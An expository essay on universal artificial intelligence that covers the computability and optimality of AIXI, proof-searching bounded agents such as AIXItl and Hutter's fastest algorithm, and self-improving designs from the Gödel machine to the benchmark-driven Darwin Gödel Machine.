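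Suppose AIXI is given n and an encrypted message, and is rewarded for recovering the original. It has to learn a short program that divides n by successive primes until it finds a factor, then uses the factors to decrypt the message. The program's length does not grow with n, so AIXI needs little evidence to identify it. For 8,633, the program makes 24 divisions. For a real key, where n has about 600 digits, it could need around 10^300. This makes no difference to AIXI, because its formula weights programs by length and not by running time.

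A mathematician trying to break the cipher would look for theorems that rule out most of the candidates, but AIXI does not need them because it can try every candidate. Hutter regards distinguishing efficient use of data from efficient use of computing time as one of the key insights behind the theory. This distinction also explains why he expected logic to matter when computing time is limited.

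### Is deduction unnecessary, or does it come free?

An agent with this much computing power can also be described as having a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. For any sentence S in the language of a formal system, we can write a program that checks all possible proofs in order of length and stops if it finds a proof of S. This program halts exactly when S is provable, so an agent with a halting oracle would know every theorem of the system without having to find a proof. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a chapter on computability.

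AIXI's formula presupposes the answers to such questions, because its last sum covers the programs that print a certain string, and whether a program will ever print a certain string is a halting question. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can directly affect the agent's actions. In its construction, the agent sees observations that encode a number n. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2. After action β, the environment runs the nth search on a list and gives a reward of 1 if the search succeeds. If the search never succeeds, the environment runs forever without printing anything, and the agent gets no reward.

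Leike and Hutter choose the universal computer so that this environment has weight 1/2 and the usual mixture of all environments has weight 1/8. If the search succeeds, β is worth at least 1/2, while α is worth at most 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the search never succeeds, α is worth at least 1/4 and β at most 1/8. The values of α and β differ by at least 1/8 in both cases, so any agent that always stays within 1/9 of the optimum must take β exactly when the search succeeds. If the nth search looks for a proof of the nth sentence of arithmetic, the agent's actions separate the provable sentences from the unprovable ones.

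This counts against a strong reading of Hutter's claim. AIXI applies no rules of inference, but in this environment it needs information about what follows from the axioms, which its definition supplies without a search. A real machine would have to search for the proofs, and the search would never end when no proof exists.

Hutter could correctly reply that a halting oracle is not a source of deduction, since it goes beyond what the axioms can prove. For example, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them never halts. That is the oracle's output, but Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove it. AIXI still depends on logical facts, however, so the 2002 claim is correct about the steps by which AIXI chooses an action but misleading about the information those steps require.

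### How far AIXI is from a computer program

Leike and Hutter's construction depends on a specially chosen universal computer, but they also prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal computer. If some program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what the simulation predicted, then 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviated. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so if it kept following the simulation, its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But the expected reward for deviating is always at least w. Since AIXI maximises expected reward, it would deviate, and the simulation would be wrong. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it also cannot be one of its own hypotheses, which matters for agents that face copies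 of themselves.

Some uncomputable things are harder to approach than others. The coherent probabilities of Mercier and colleagues were limit computable, which means that a program's guesses get as close to them as we like, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Limit computable quantities are the ones that a computer with a single halting oracle could calculate. Harder ones need a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that may themselves consult the first, and so on. Leike and Hutter worked out how many levels are enough for different agents:

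| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Actions within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with no fixed lifetime, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with no fixed lifetime, revised definition | 2 | 1 |

Accepting actions within a small margin of optimal lowers the level by one in every row, because exact optimality requires the agent to detect ties. When two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but a program that estimates the values ever more closely may keep switching which one it ranks higher, and it can never confirm that they are equal.

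The other saving comes from correcting a fault in the original definition, which counted only futures in which the environment goes on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further reward. The original agent chooses the second action. The revised definition counts all rewards, including those received before an ending, so its agent chooses the first.

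Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that a program can compute its choices through a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Otherwise, they say, the agent could not guide practical work. The nearly optimal version of the revised agent is limit computable, and the amount by which it falls short of optimal can shrink towards zero over time. However, the guesses converge extremely slowly, and AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, searches for proofs instead.

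### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

The probabilities AIXI assigns to the next symbol can sum to less than 1, which breaks a rule of probability, although AIXI is usually described as purely probabilistic. This happens because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose that, after some history, half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print 0 next, a quarter to programs that print 1, and a quarter to programs that never print again. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then sum to 3/4. Mathematicians call an assignment whose probabilities may sum to less than 1 in this way a semimeasure.

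If another symbol is certain to follow, this is incoherent in the sense of the betting argument. An agent that sold tickets at its own probabilities would charge a total of 0.75 for one ticket on each symbol, and then have to pay out 1.

No algorithm can identify all the silent programs, so they cannot be deleted in advance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, place several versions of Solomonoff's prior in the same hierarchy of oracles. For some universal computers, a version that counts only programs with endless output is not even limit computable. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities at each step, to 2/3 and 1/3 in this case. This version is limit computable, but it ignores the silent programs.

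Another common interpretation treats the missing quarter as the probability that the environment ends or the agent dies. Adding death as a third outcome makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the gap tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating the gap as ignorance instead. The agent then knows only that 0 has probability at least 1/2 and 1 has probability at least 1/4, so the probability of 0 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The agent values an action by its expected utility under the least favourable of these distributions.

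Suppose that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, which leaves a gap of 1/4, and that an action is worth 4 if the symbol is 0 and 8 if it is 1. If the gap means death, which is worth 0, the action is worth 2 + 2 = 4. If the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, it is worth about 5.33. If the gap means ignorance, the missing quarter goes to the worse symbol, 0, and the action is worth 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

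When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the pessimistic rule gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst that can follow a gap is no further reward. In other cases, the interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if the gap means death. But if the gap means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

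Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling might be better. Assuming the worst does have a computational advantage, since a program can approximate the resulting values from below for a wide range of utility functions. Hutter remarked in 2003 that the gap might resemble something in Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability that leaves some belief uncommitted. The prior does not settle which programs will ever print another symbol, and all of these proposals are responses to that logical question.

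### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to have a stronger property, universal optimality, meaning that no program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles, but he presented this as a claim, not a theorem.

The prior depends on the universal computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This matters little for prediction, since changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of computer can make an agent act very badly. The proof starts with any computable way of behaving, however foolish, such as always pressing the same button. It then defines an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments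 as long as the agent presses that button, but gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell, once the agent does anything else. They construct a universal computer that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture ε/2, where ε is a small number.

As long as the agent keeps pressing the button, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights and the agent never learns that the threat is empty. With rewards between 0 and 1, pressing anything else is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will keep pressing the button as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so, which is rational given its prior.

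Requiring such computers to be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short program would not exclude them, because the one with the hell environment needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to do this, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Also requiring that the ordinary computer be able to imitate the suspect one with a short program does exclude complicated dogmas, but somebody still has to decide which computer counts as ordinary. The problem resembles that of the priests in Davis's example, where two people with coherent beliefs drew opposite conclusions from the same photographs. Here, though, the agent's caution prevents it from collecting the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

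The result undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal computer as the measure, but if it uses a different one, it can score almost as low as any agent can. If the measure uses a suitably chosen computer, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

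Hutter had also proved AIXI to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than an agent in some environment, the two must choose differently at some point. For the first such point, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

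Some guarantees still hold. AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own behaviour converges to the true value, although it may never learn what other behaviour would have earned. It also succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because threats about the distant future then don't affect its choices. And a Bayesian agent's performance approaches the best possible if it considers only environments in which no mistake is permanent (technically, ergodic Markov decision processes) and looks further and further ahead.

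AIXI's underlying weakness is that it explores too little, because it explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds extra exploration. In any computable environment, and whichever universal computer is used, the average difference between its value and the best value still available goes to zero. But this requires BayesExp to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also relative only to what is still possible from the agent's current position, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where every action gives almost no reward.

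## AIXItl: a bounded agent that searches for proofs

AIXI doesn't need deduction because it is defined by a formula that relies on answers no program can compute. An agent on a real computer can't have those answers. Hutter addressed this problem near the end of the 2000 paper he recommended on the Everything list, where he brought logic into his theory by using it in the design of the agent now known as AIXItl.

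### Limiting the environments

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to limit the environments it considers. Hutter first considers a mixture of only those environments whose programs have at most l bits and calculate their probabilities within t steps. Each environment keeps the weight set by its program's length, and the agent plans with this mixture as AIXI plans with the full one. None of these programs can run forever, so the agent is computable, and the mixture approaches AIXI's prior as t and l grow.

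Suppose the agent has M possible actions, can receive N different inputs, and looks h cycles ahead. It has to consider (M·N)^h possible futures, and each decision takes on the order of (M·N)^h · 2^l · t steps. In a game like chess, where each side has about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead gives 900³, or 729 million futures. If l is 20, the factor 2^l multiplies the work by about a million.

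Hutter objects less to the size of this number than to the weakness of the agents the mixture is expected to beat. An agent that knows its environment and plans by examining every future already needs about (M·N)^h · t steps. The mixture agent takes 2^l times as long, and Hutter expects it to outperform every agent of that kind. In chess, however, those agents try every line of play to a fixed depth, and with a reasonable amount of time they play very badly. The comparison does not cover good chess programs, which ignore most lines and reuse work from earlier moves. Hutter noted in December 2000 that time-limited mixtures do suit pure prediction. A predictor looks only one step ahead, so it has no tree of futures to search.

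### Programs that rate their own actions

Hutter's second design puts the limits on agents instead of environments. The candidates are programs of at most l bits that choose an action within t steps, by any method. In each cycle, AIXItl runs the candidates and takes the best action they output.

Ideally, AIXItl would take the action with the highest expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that expectation is uncomputable. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output a number, w, along with its action. This number is the candidate's own estimate of the total reward it would collect from now on if it stayed in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest w.

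Without a further condition, a program that always pressed the same button and output a claim of one billion would win every cycle. Hutter calls a program p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if it never overrates itself:

VA(p): in every cycle k and after every possible history, wₖ ≤ Vₖ(p)

Here Vₖ(p) is the expected reward, under AIXI's prior, if p chooses all actions from cycle k onwards. AIXItl admits a program p only if it finds a proof of VA(p) in a fixed formal system.

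The condition allows claims that are too low, because computation can establish lower bounds on Vₖ(p) but usually not upper ones. A candidate can run some environment programs for a while and add up the rewards they print, each multiplied by the program's weight. Rewards are never negative here, so running the programs longer can only raise the total. An upper bound would require knowing that the programs that haven't yet printed a reward never will.

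The earlier example had three environment programs with weights 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, and one cycle left. Action A gives a reward of 1 under the first program, and action B gives a reward of 3 under either of the others. A candidate with time to run only the two shorter programs can claim 8/64 for A or 6/64 for B, so it suggests A. A candidate with time to run all three can claim 9/64 for B. Both claims are valid, and AIXItl chooses B because its claim is higher. AIXI would also choose B. The claims are not divided by the total weight of the surviving programs. Dividing would not change their order, and a candidate that underestimated the total would make too high a claim.

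A candidate could do everything described so far by simulation. Proofs become useful when the short programs that have most of the weight are too slow to run. Hutter mentions programs for the digits of π, where a short program may be slow and a longer one fast. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for naming the next digit, and its shortest program has 50 bits but is too slow to run, while a fast program for it has 200 bits. A candidate that relies on simulation can run only the fast program, so it can claim only 2^−200. If it can prove that the two programs always print the same thing, it can run the fast one and claim 2^−50, which is about 10^45 times as much. This can change the agent's action, because a 100-bit environment that gives a reward of 1 for a different action would outweigh a claim of 2^−200 but not one of 2^−50.

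### The algorithm and its cost

AIXItl does the following before its first action:

1. It generates every string of l_P bits, checks whether the string encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p, and keeps the programs for which it finds one.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. It modifies the remaining programs so that any that has not answered within t steps stops and outputs a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.

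In every cycle after that, AIXItl runs the remaining programs on the history so far, takes the action with the highest claimed value, and receives the next observation and reward. The history includes the actions AIXItl took, since most programs will have output different ones. AIXItl keeps the programs whose actions it didn't take, because they may output the best action in a later cycle.

Hutter's Theorem 14 compares AIXItl with any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P bits. According to the theorem, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program, which means that the claim AIXItl acts on is always at least as high as that program's. The costs are:

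- setup: of the order l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking one takes about l_P² steps
- each cycle: of the order t · 2^l steps

With l = 20, there are about a million programs to run. If each may take a million steps, a cycle takes about 10^12 steps, which is feasible on current hardware. But 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. The setup takes far more steps than a cycle: with l_P = 1,000, checking the roughly 10^301 candidate proofs takes about 10^307. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Choosing a smaller l_P helps little, because the last line of a proof of VA(p) must contain the program p, so the proof is always longer than the program.

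The setup happens only once, and in theory it can do a great deal of work in advance. Hutter's example is again the RSA cipher. With enough setup time, AIXItl could find the factors of the key, after which decryption is easy. For the toy key 8,633, one candidate program has the primes 89 and 97 written into its code. No practical amount of setup time would be enough to factor a real key.

The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it compares claims, not rewards. Each program's claim assumes that the program will stay in control, but AIXItl may switch programs at every cycle. Suppose a program has a two-cycle plan that earns 0 in the first cycle and 10 in the second, and it correctly claims 10. AIXItl takes the plan's first action. In the second cycle, the program finds the right action again but runs out of time to finish its estimate, so it outputs a claim of 0, which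 is valid because low claims always are. AIXItl then follows another program that claims 1, and earns 1 instead of 10, even though it acted on the highest claim in both cycles, as the theorem requires.

Hutter recognises the related problem that a program may steer the environment into a situation only it can handle, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game. He expects this to matter little when the agent's life divides into loosely connected episodes, since replacing a chess player between games does no harm.

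### A fast algorithm for any well-defined problem

Two months after the mailing-list exchange, a journal published a second construction of this kind. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, considers problems with an exact specification, such as multiplying two matrices. The user supplies a program that solves the problem, however slowly, and the algorithm looks for faster programs that provably do the same. It runs three processes side by side:

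- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program p always gives the same output as the original and never takes longer than a stated time bound. It puts each such program on a list.
- Process B also gets 10%. It works out the time bounds of the listed programs for the input at hand.
- Process C gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes. Each restart is a chance to switch to a better program.

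For every program p that has such a proof, with time bound t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor 5 comes from the restarts. Suppose A and B have already found a program with a bound of 1,025 steps. The run of 1,024 steps may just fail to finish, and the run of 2,048 will then succeed. Together with the earlier runs, this makes 4,095 steps for C. Since C gets only 80% of the time, the total is about 5,119, just under 5 × 1,025.

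The standard method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes a multiple of n^2.81. Process A in Hutter's algorithm will eventually find Strassen's method without being given it. If an unknown method takes only a multiple of n² log n steps, and the necessary proofs exist, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times as many steps as that method for large enough matrices.

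"Large enough" means enormous, however, because the constant c is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, this is roughly 10^309 steps. A matrix multiplication method that takes n^2.81 steps would run that long only on matrices with about 10^110 rows. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and presents the result partly as a warning about notation that hides constant factors. An agent that solves the same kind of problem repeatedly can at least keep its list of proofs and spend these steps only once.

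*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) proposes a simpler version that searches for proofs and runs programs in one loop with a doubling time budget. Chedid derives a running time of order L² · t_p(x), with no large constant added. But the loop gives a proof of L bits only a fraction 2^−L of its budget, so it cannot write the proof out until the budget reaches L · 2^L steps, which is about 10^304 for a 1,000-bit proof. Chedid's bound can therefore hold only for inputs on which the fast program itself takes astronomically long.

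Besides speeding things up, logic supplies a restriction on which programs the theorem covers, and the theorem could not hold without some such restriction. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one, so no algorithm can stay within a factor of five of them all. Hutter avoids this by comparing his algorithm only with programs that have proofs of correctness and of a time bound. He considers the restriction mild for many practical problems, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified task usually prove that it works. It matters more where no good time bound is easy to calculate, as with some programs for the travelling salesman problem. The guarantee then weakens to a factor of 5 + d, where d is huge.

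The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the algorithm is correct only if its formal system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a wrong program is right. A proof within the system that the algorithm is correct would therefore also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system of this kind. Hutter's argument for the algorithm has to be made from outside the system. AIXItl depends on its axioms in the same way, since a proof of a false VA(p) could let in the program that claims one billion.

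### Does a bounded agent need the proofs?

AIXItl's proofs are about programs, not the world the agent acts in. It finishes them before its first observation, so they use nothing it has seen. An engineer could run the setup on another computer, copy the surviving programs to the agent and delete the proofs, and the agent would behave the same way. After setup, the agent runs these programs and compares the future reward each one estimates for itself. Some of the programs might reason logically about keys and drawers, but the design doesn't require it. AIXItl uses logic to certify the programs' estimates, a narrower role than McCarthy and Hayes had in mind for it.

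Certification also excludes good programs. Some never overestimate their expected reward, but this either has no proof or has only proofs that are too long. Others choose good actions but cannot justify them in the required form. Suppose a program chooses moves using a learned evaluation of positions, and its true expected reward is 0.9. If no positive lower bound on that reward can be proved, the program has to report an estimate of 0, and AIXItl will prefer a program whose true and reported values are both 0.2. Hutter doubts that programs beyond a certain level of complexity produce good actions without some process of justification. He concedes that it may be impossible to turn that justification into a reasonable estimate of expected reward within a reasonable time.

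In an extreme case AIXItl admits no programs at all. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a universal computer that behaves normally unless a certain program q halts. If q halted, every candidate would claim an expected reward of 2, although rewards are scaled so that no expected reward exceeds 1. q never halts, so the candidates behave just as they would on the ordinary computer, but the formal system cannot prove that q never halts. A proof of VA(p) for any candidate p would also prove this, so no such proof exists and AIXItl's list stays empty. Leike's thesis concludes that AIXItl can fail because of its formal system, in addition to the problems with the choice of universal computer that it shares with AIXI.

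Hutter describes an alternative that can use less logic. A program can check its claim in every cycle and output 0 whenever it cannot justify a higher value. This check can be a proof about the current case, but it need not be. For example, if a program only adds up weighted rewards from environment programs it has run, its claim cannot be too high. Hutter treats such programs as a special case of AIXItl because VA(p) is easy to prove by inspecting their code.

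A designer could use the same fact to remove the proof search. The designer would write one fixed routine that simulates each candidate against environment programs and calculates its claim, and would prove once that the routine never overestimates. Any program could then suggest actions, and the agent would never have to prove anything. But it would lose the shortcut in the π example, where a proof replaced a computation too long to carry out. Such shortcuts are the best reason AIXItl offers for giving a bounded agent some logic, and they support the weaker reading of Hutter's 2002 remark, that logic is useful in building such an agent.

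Theorem 14 shows that proof search is sufficient for one kind of optimality, which is defined by comparison with programs that have proofs. It doesn't show that every optimal bounded agent must use logic, and it doesn't support Jürgen Schmidhuber's claim that the best general methods need proof search.

Some computable versions of AIXI also work without proof search. Leike and Hutter showed that a program's guesses can settle on nearly optimal actions, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that one can stop such a program when its time runs out. The thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" by comparison, and adds that the simpler method converges to AIXI as its resources grow, which AIXItl does not always do. Hutter stated in 2000 that AIXItl converges too, but Wyeth and Hutter say that this depends on the strength of the proof system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)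 also describes approximating AIXI from below with algorithms that are guaranteed to improve with more computation. However, convergence is a weak guarantee for an agent with a fixed budget, because it does not show how the agent compares with other programs that have the same budget, which is the comparison Theorem 14 is meant to make.

Another way to avoid proofs is to write the hypotheses in programming languages in which every program halts, as Katayama (2018) does in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. The agent then needs no limit on program length. There are still infinitely many programs, but the agent can calculate the value of an action as precisely as it likes. If the programs it has not yet examined hold 0.001 of the total weight, and the total reward lies between 0 and 10, they can change the value by at most 0.01. Exact ties are still a problem,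 as they are for AIXI, but Katayama removes them with probability 1 by adding small random amounts to the prior.

The comparison with AIXItl in Katayama's title is misleading, because Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent that limits the length and running time of environment programs. That description fits Hutter's first attempt, the time-limited mixture, not the agent that searches for proofs. Katayama's result shows that an agent can be computable and consider hypotheses of any length without proving anything. But it sets no limit on how long the agent may take to decide, and Hutter turned to proofs to get such a limit.

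## The Gödel machine and its successors

AIXItl does all its proving before its first observation and can never change its proof search procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked with Hutter at IDSIA, removed both restrictions in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that keeps searching for proofs while it acts. The program rewrites any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. This design is the strongest case so far for giving logic a role in an agent with limited resources.

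### How the machine rewrites itself

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any known learning algorithm and need not be a good one. The solver gets a fixed share of the computing time and a proof searcher gets the rest. Both belong to one program, p, which also stores axioms about:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory
- the goals, including rewards, the costs of computing and acting, and a utility function such as expected total reward over the machine's remaining life
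- the environment, as far as the designer knows it
- the initial contents of the memory, including p itself
- arithmetic and probability theory

The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, and tries to prove a "target theorem" about it:

expected utility of switching to switchprog at time t > expected utility of continuing to run p

If the machine finds a proof before time t, it transfers control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of p. The proofs can use the machine's observations, because one instruction turns the current contents of any stable part of memory, such as a recent camera image, into a theorem.

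The rule considers one candidate at a time without being greedy, because the value of continuing to run p includes any better rewrites that p might find later. Suppose the initial solver would earn 100 over the rest of the machine's life, and rewrite A would earn 105. If p is likely to find a rewrite worth 120 soon, continuing may be worth 110. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and does not adopt A. When such a machine proves a target theorem, switching now is worth more than waiting for something better. Schmidhuber calls this result the Global Optimality Theorem.

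The theorem is "global" only in a weak sense, because it compares switching now with continuing to run p and does not show that the new program is the best one for the hardware. A machine that never finds a proof satisfies the theorem trivially.

The comparison also makes target theorems hard to prove. A candidate in AIXItl needs only a lower bound on its own reward, but a target theorem must put an upper bound on the value of the whole future search. Schmidhuber answers that the machine need only prove which value is higher, without calculating either. If switchprog doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher and changes nothing else, the new machine can find whatever the old one would have found sooner. In another of his examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route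 on the way.

### The claim that the best methods need proof search

Schmidhuber discusses AIXItl and Hutter's fast algorithm for well-defined problems under the heading "Best General Methods Need Proof Searchers!" Later in the paper, he argues that an agent can quickly check whether a puzzle is solved, but would need a whole lifetime to measure how much reward a program earns over a lifetime, so it could test only one. The agent can instead use a proof to predict the result of such a test, and checking a proof is fast.

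In a later paper, also titled *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber explains why he prefers the design to Hutter's. AIXItl and the fast algorithm can never improve their proof searchers, so their constant overheads never shrink, and he estimates that these are typically far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one if it proves the change worthwhile. It also proves only what its goal requires, whereas the fast algorithm looks for programs that are correct on every input, even if the user cares about only one. Its utility function can be any that a formal language can express, such as worst-case reward.

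However, the machine has to find its first improvement with its original searcher. That searcher tries short programs that write proofs, instead of listing raw proofs as AIXItl does, and gives a program of b bits about 2^−b of the search time. If a 20-bit program can write the required proof in 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^9 steps. If the shortest such program has 100 bits, the search takes about 10^33 steps, or 40 million years at 10^18 steps a second. A program that proves something useful about a real learning system would probably be longer than 100 bits.

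The argument against testing is also too strong. An agent does not need to watch a program for a lifetime if its tasks are similar, because a hundred of them give a fair estimate of how the program will do on the rest. This assumes that later tasks will resemble earlier ones, but a proof about future reward also needs an axiom about the future. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the machine would delete its proof searcher, because repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward. This does not refute his claim, which is about general methods, and the machine needed the searcher to discover that it should make this change. But it does mean that the best program for a particular environment may contain no proof searcher.

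### What the machine cannot prove

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove to be one, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either. But engineers often adopt changes without proof because the changes worked in tests.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no computable gate that must accept or reject each proposed change in finite time can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. Suppose the proposed change is "carry on as before, but also run program x, and collect an extra reward if x ever halts". This is an improvement exactly when x halts, so a perfect gate would solve the halting problem. A gate can check every proposal if the list is finite and each evaluation has a time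 limit, but its verdicts then apply only to the score within that limit. If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine rejects every change that is not an improvement, but it may fail to accept some that are.

That condition is stronger than the one in Schmidhuber's theorem, which assumes only that the axioms are consistent. For example, axioms stating that the shop is open until 8:30 every day are consistent, but on a public holiday, when the shop is closed, the machine would still prove that it should go out, and would come home without food. Axioms about probabilities make such mistakes less likely, but they can also be wrong. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to a self-improvement program for language models, but it takes the axioms and the utility function as given, so someone still has to specify them correctly.

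Schmidhuber also states that the machine will never do worse than its initial strategy. This holds only if that strategy already includes the time spent on proof search. If half the time goes to a search that never succeeds, the initial solver would have done better alone. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for a machine to rely on the proofs its rewritten self will find, because the theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

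### Replacing proofs with benchmark scores

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could feasibly implement the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known design built on such agents drops the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a coding agent an extra testing tool, may not help, because its effect depends on the tasks and on the training of the agent's language model. Faster proof search would not solve this problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive a tool's effect on a language model.

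The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with an archive of one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
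3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent can be kept even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that required a higher score at every step would have excluded those ancestors and therefore their descendants, including the best agent. A Gödel machine can also accept a temporary loss in principle, because its target theorem covers the rest of its lifetime.

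The search ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: the human-checked version of SWE-bench, whose problems are all in Python, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark not used in the search.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
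| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The machine found improvements that a programmer would recognise, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or making several attempts at a task and having a second model choose the best one. Both self-modification and the archive mattered. Progress soon slowed when the initial agent made all the changes, and without the archive, each new agent had to build on the latest one, so a bad change made further progress harder.

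The gains on unfamiliar models and tasks are good evidence that the improvements are real, but the Polyglot scores show a weakness of selecting agents by test score. The first agent scored almost the same on the full benchmark as on the 50 tasks, while the winner's score fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark. For an agent whose true rate is 30.7%, chance alone moves a 50-task score by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky agents.

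The design also assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The system itself can only estimate this value from tests. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists Schmidhuber among the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers, so he has also pursued self-improvement without proof search. He had already done so in the 1990s, with an algorithm that undid self-modifications unless faster reward had followed them.

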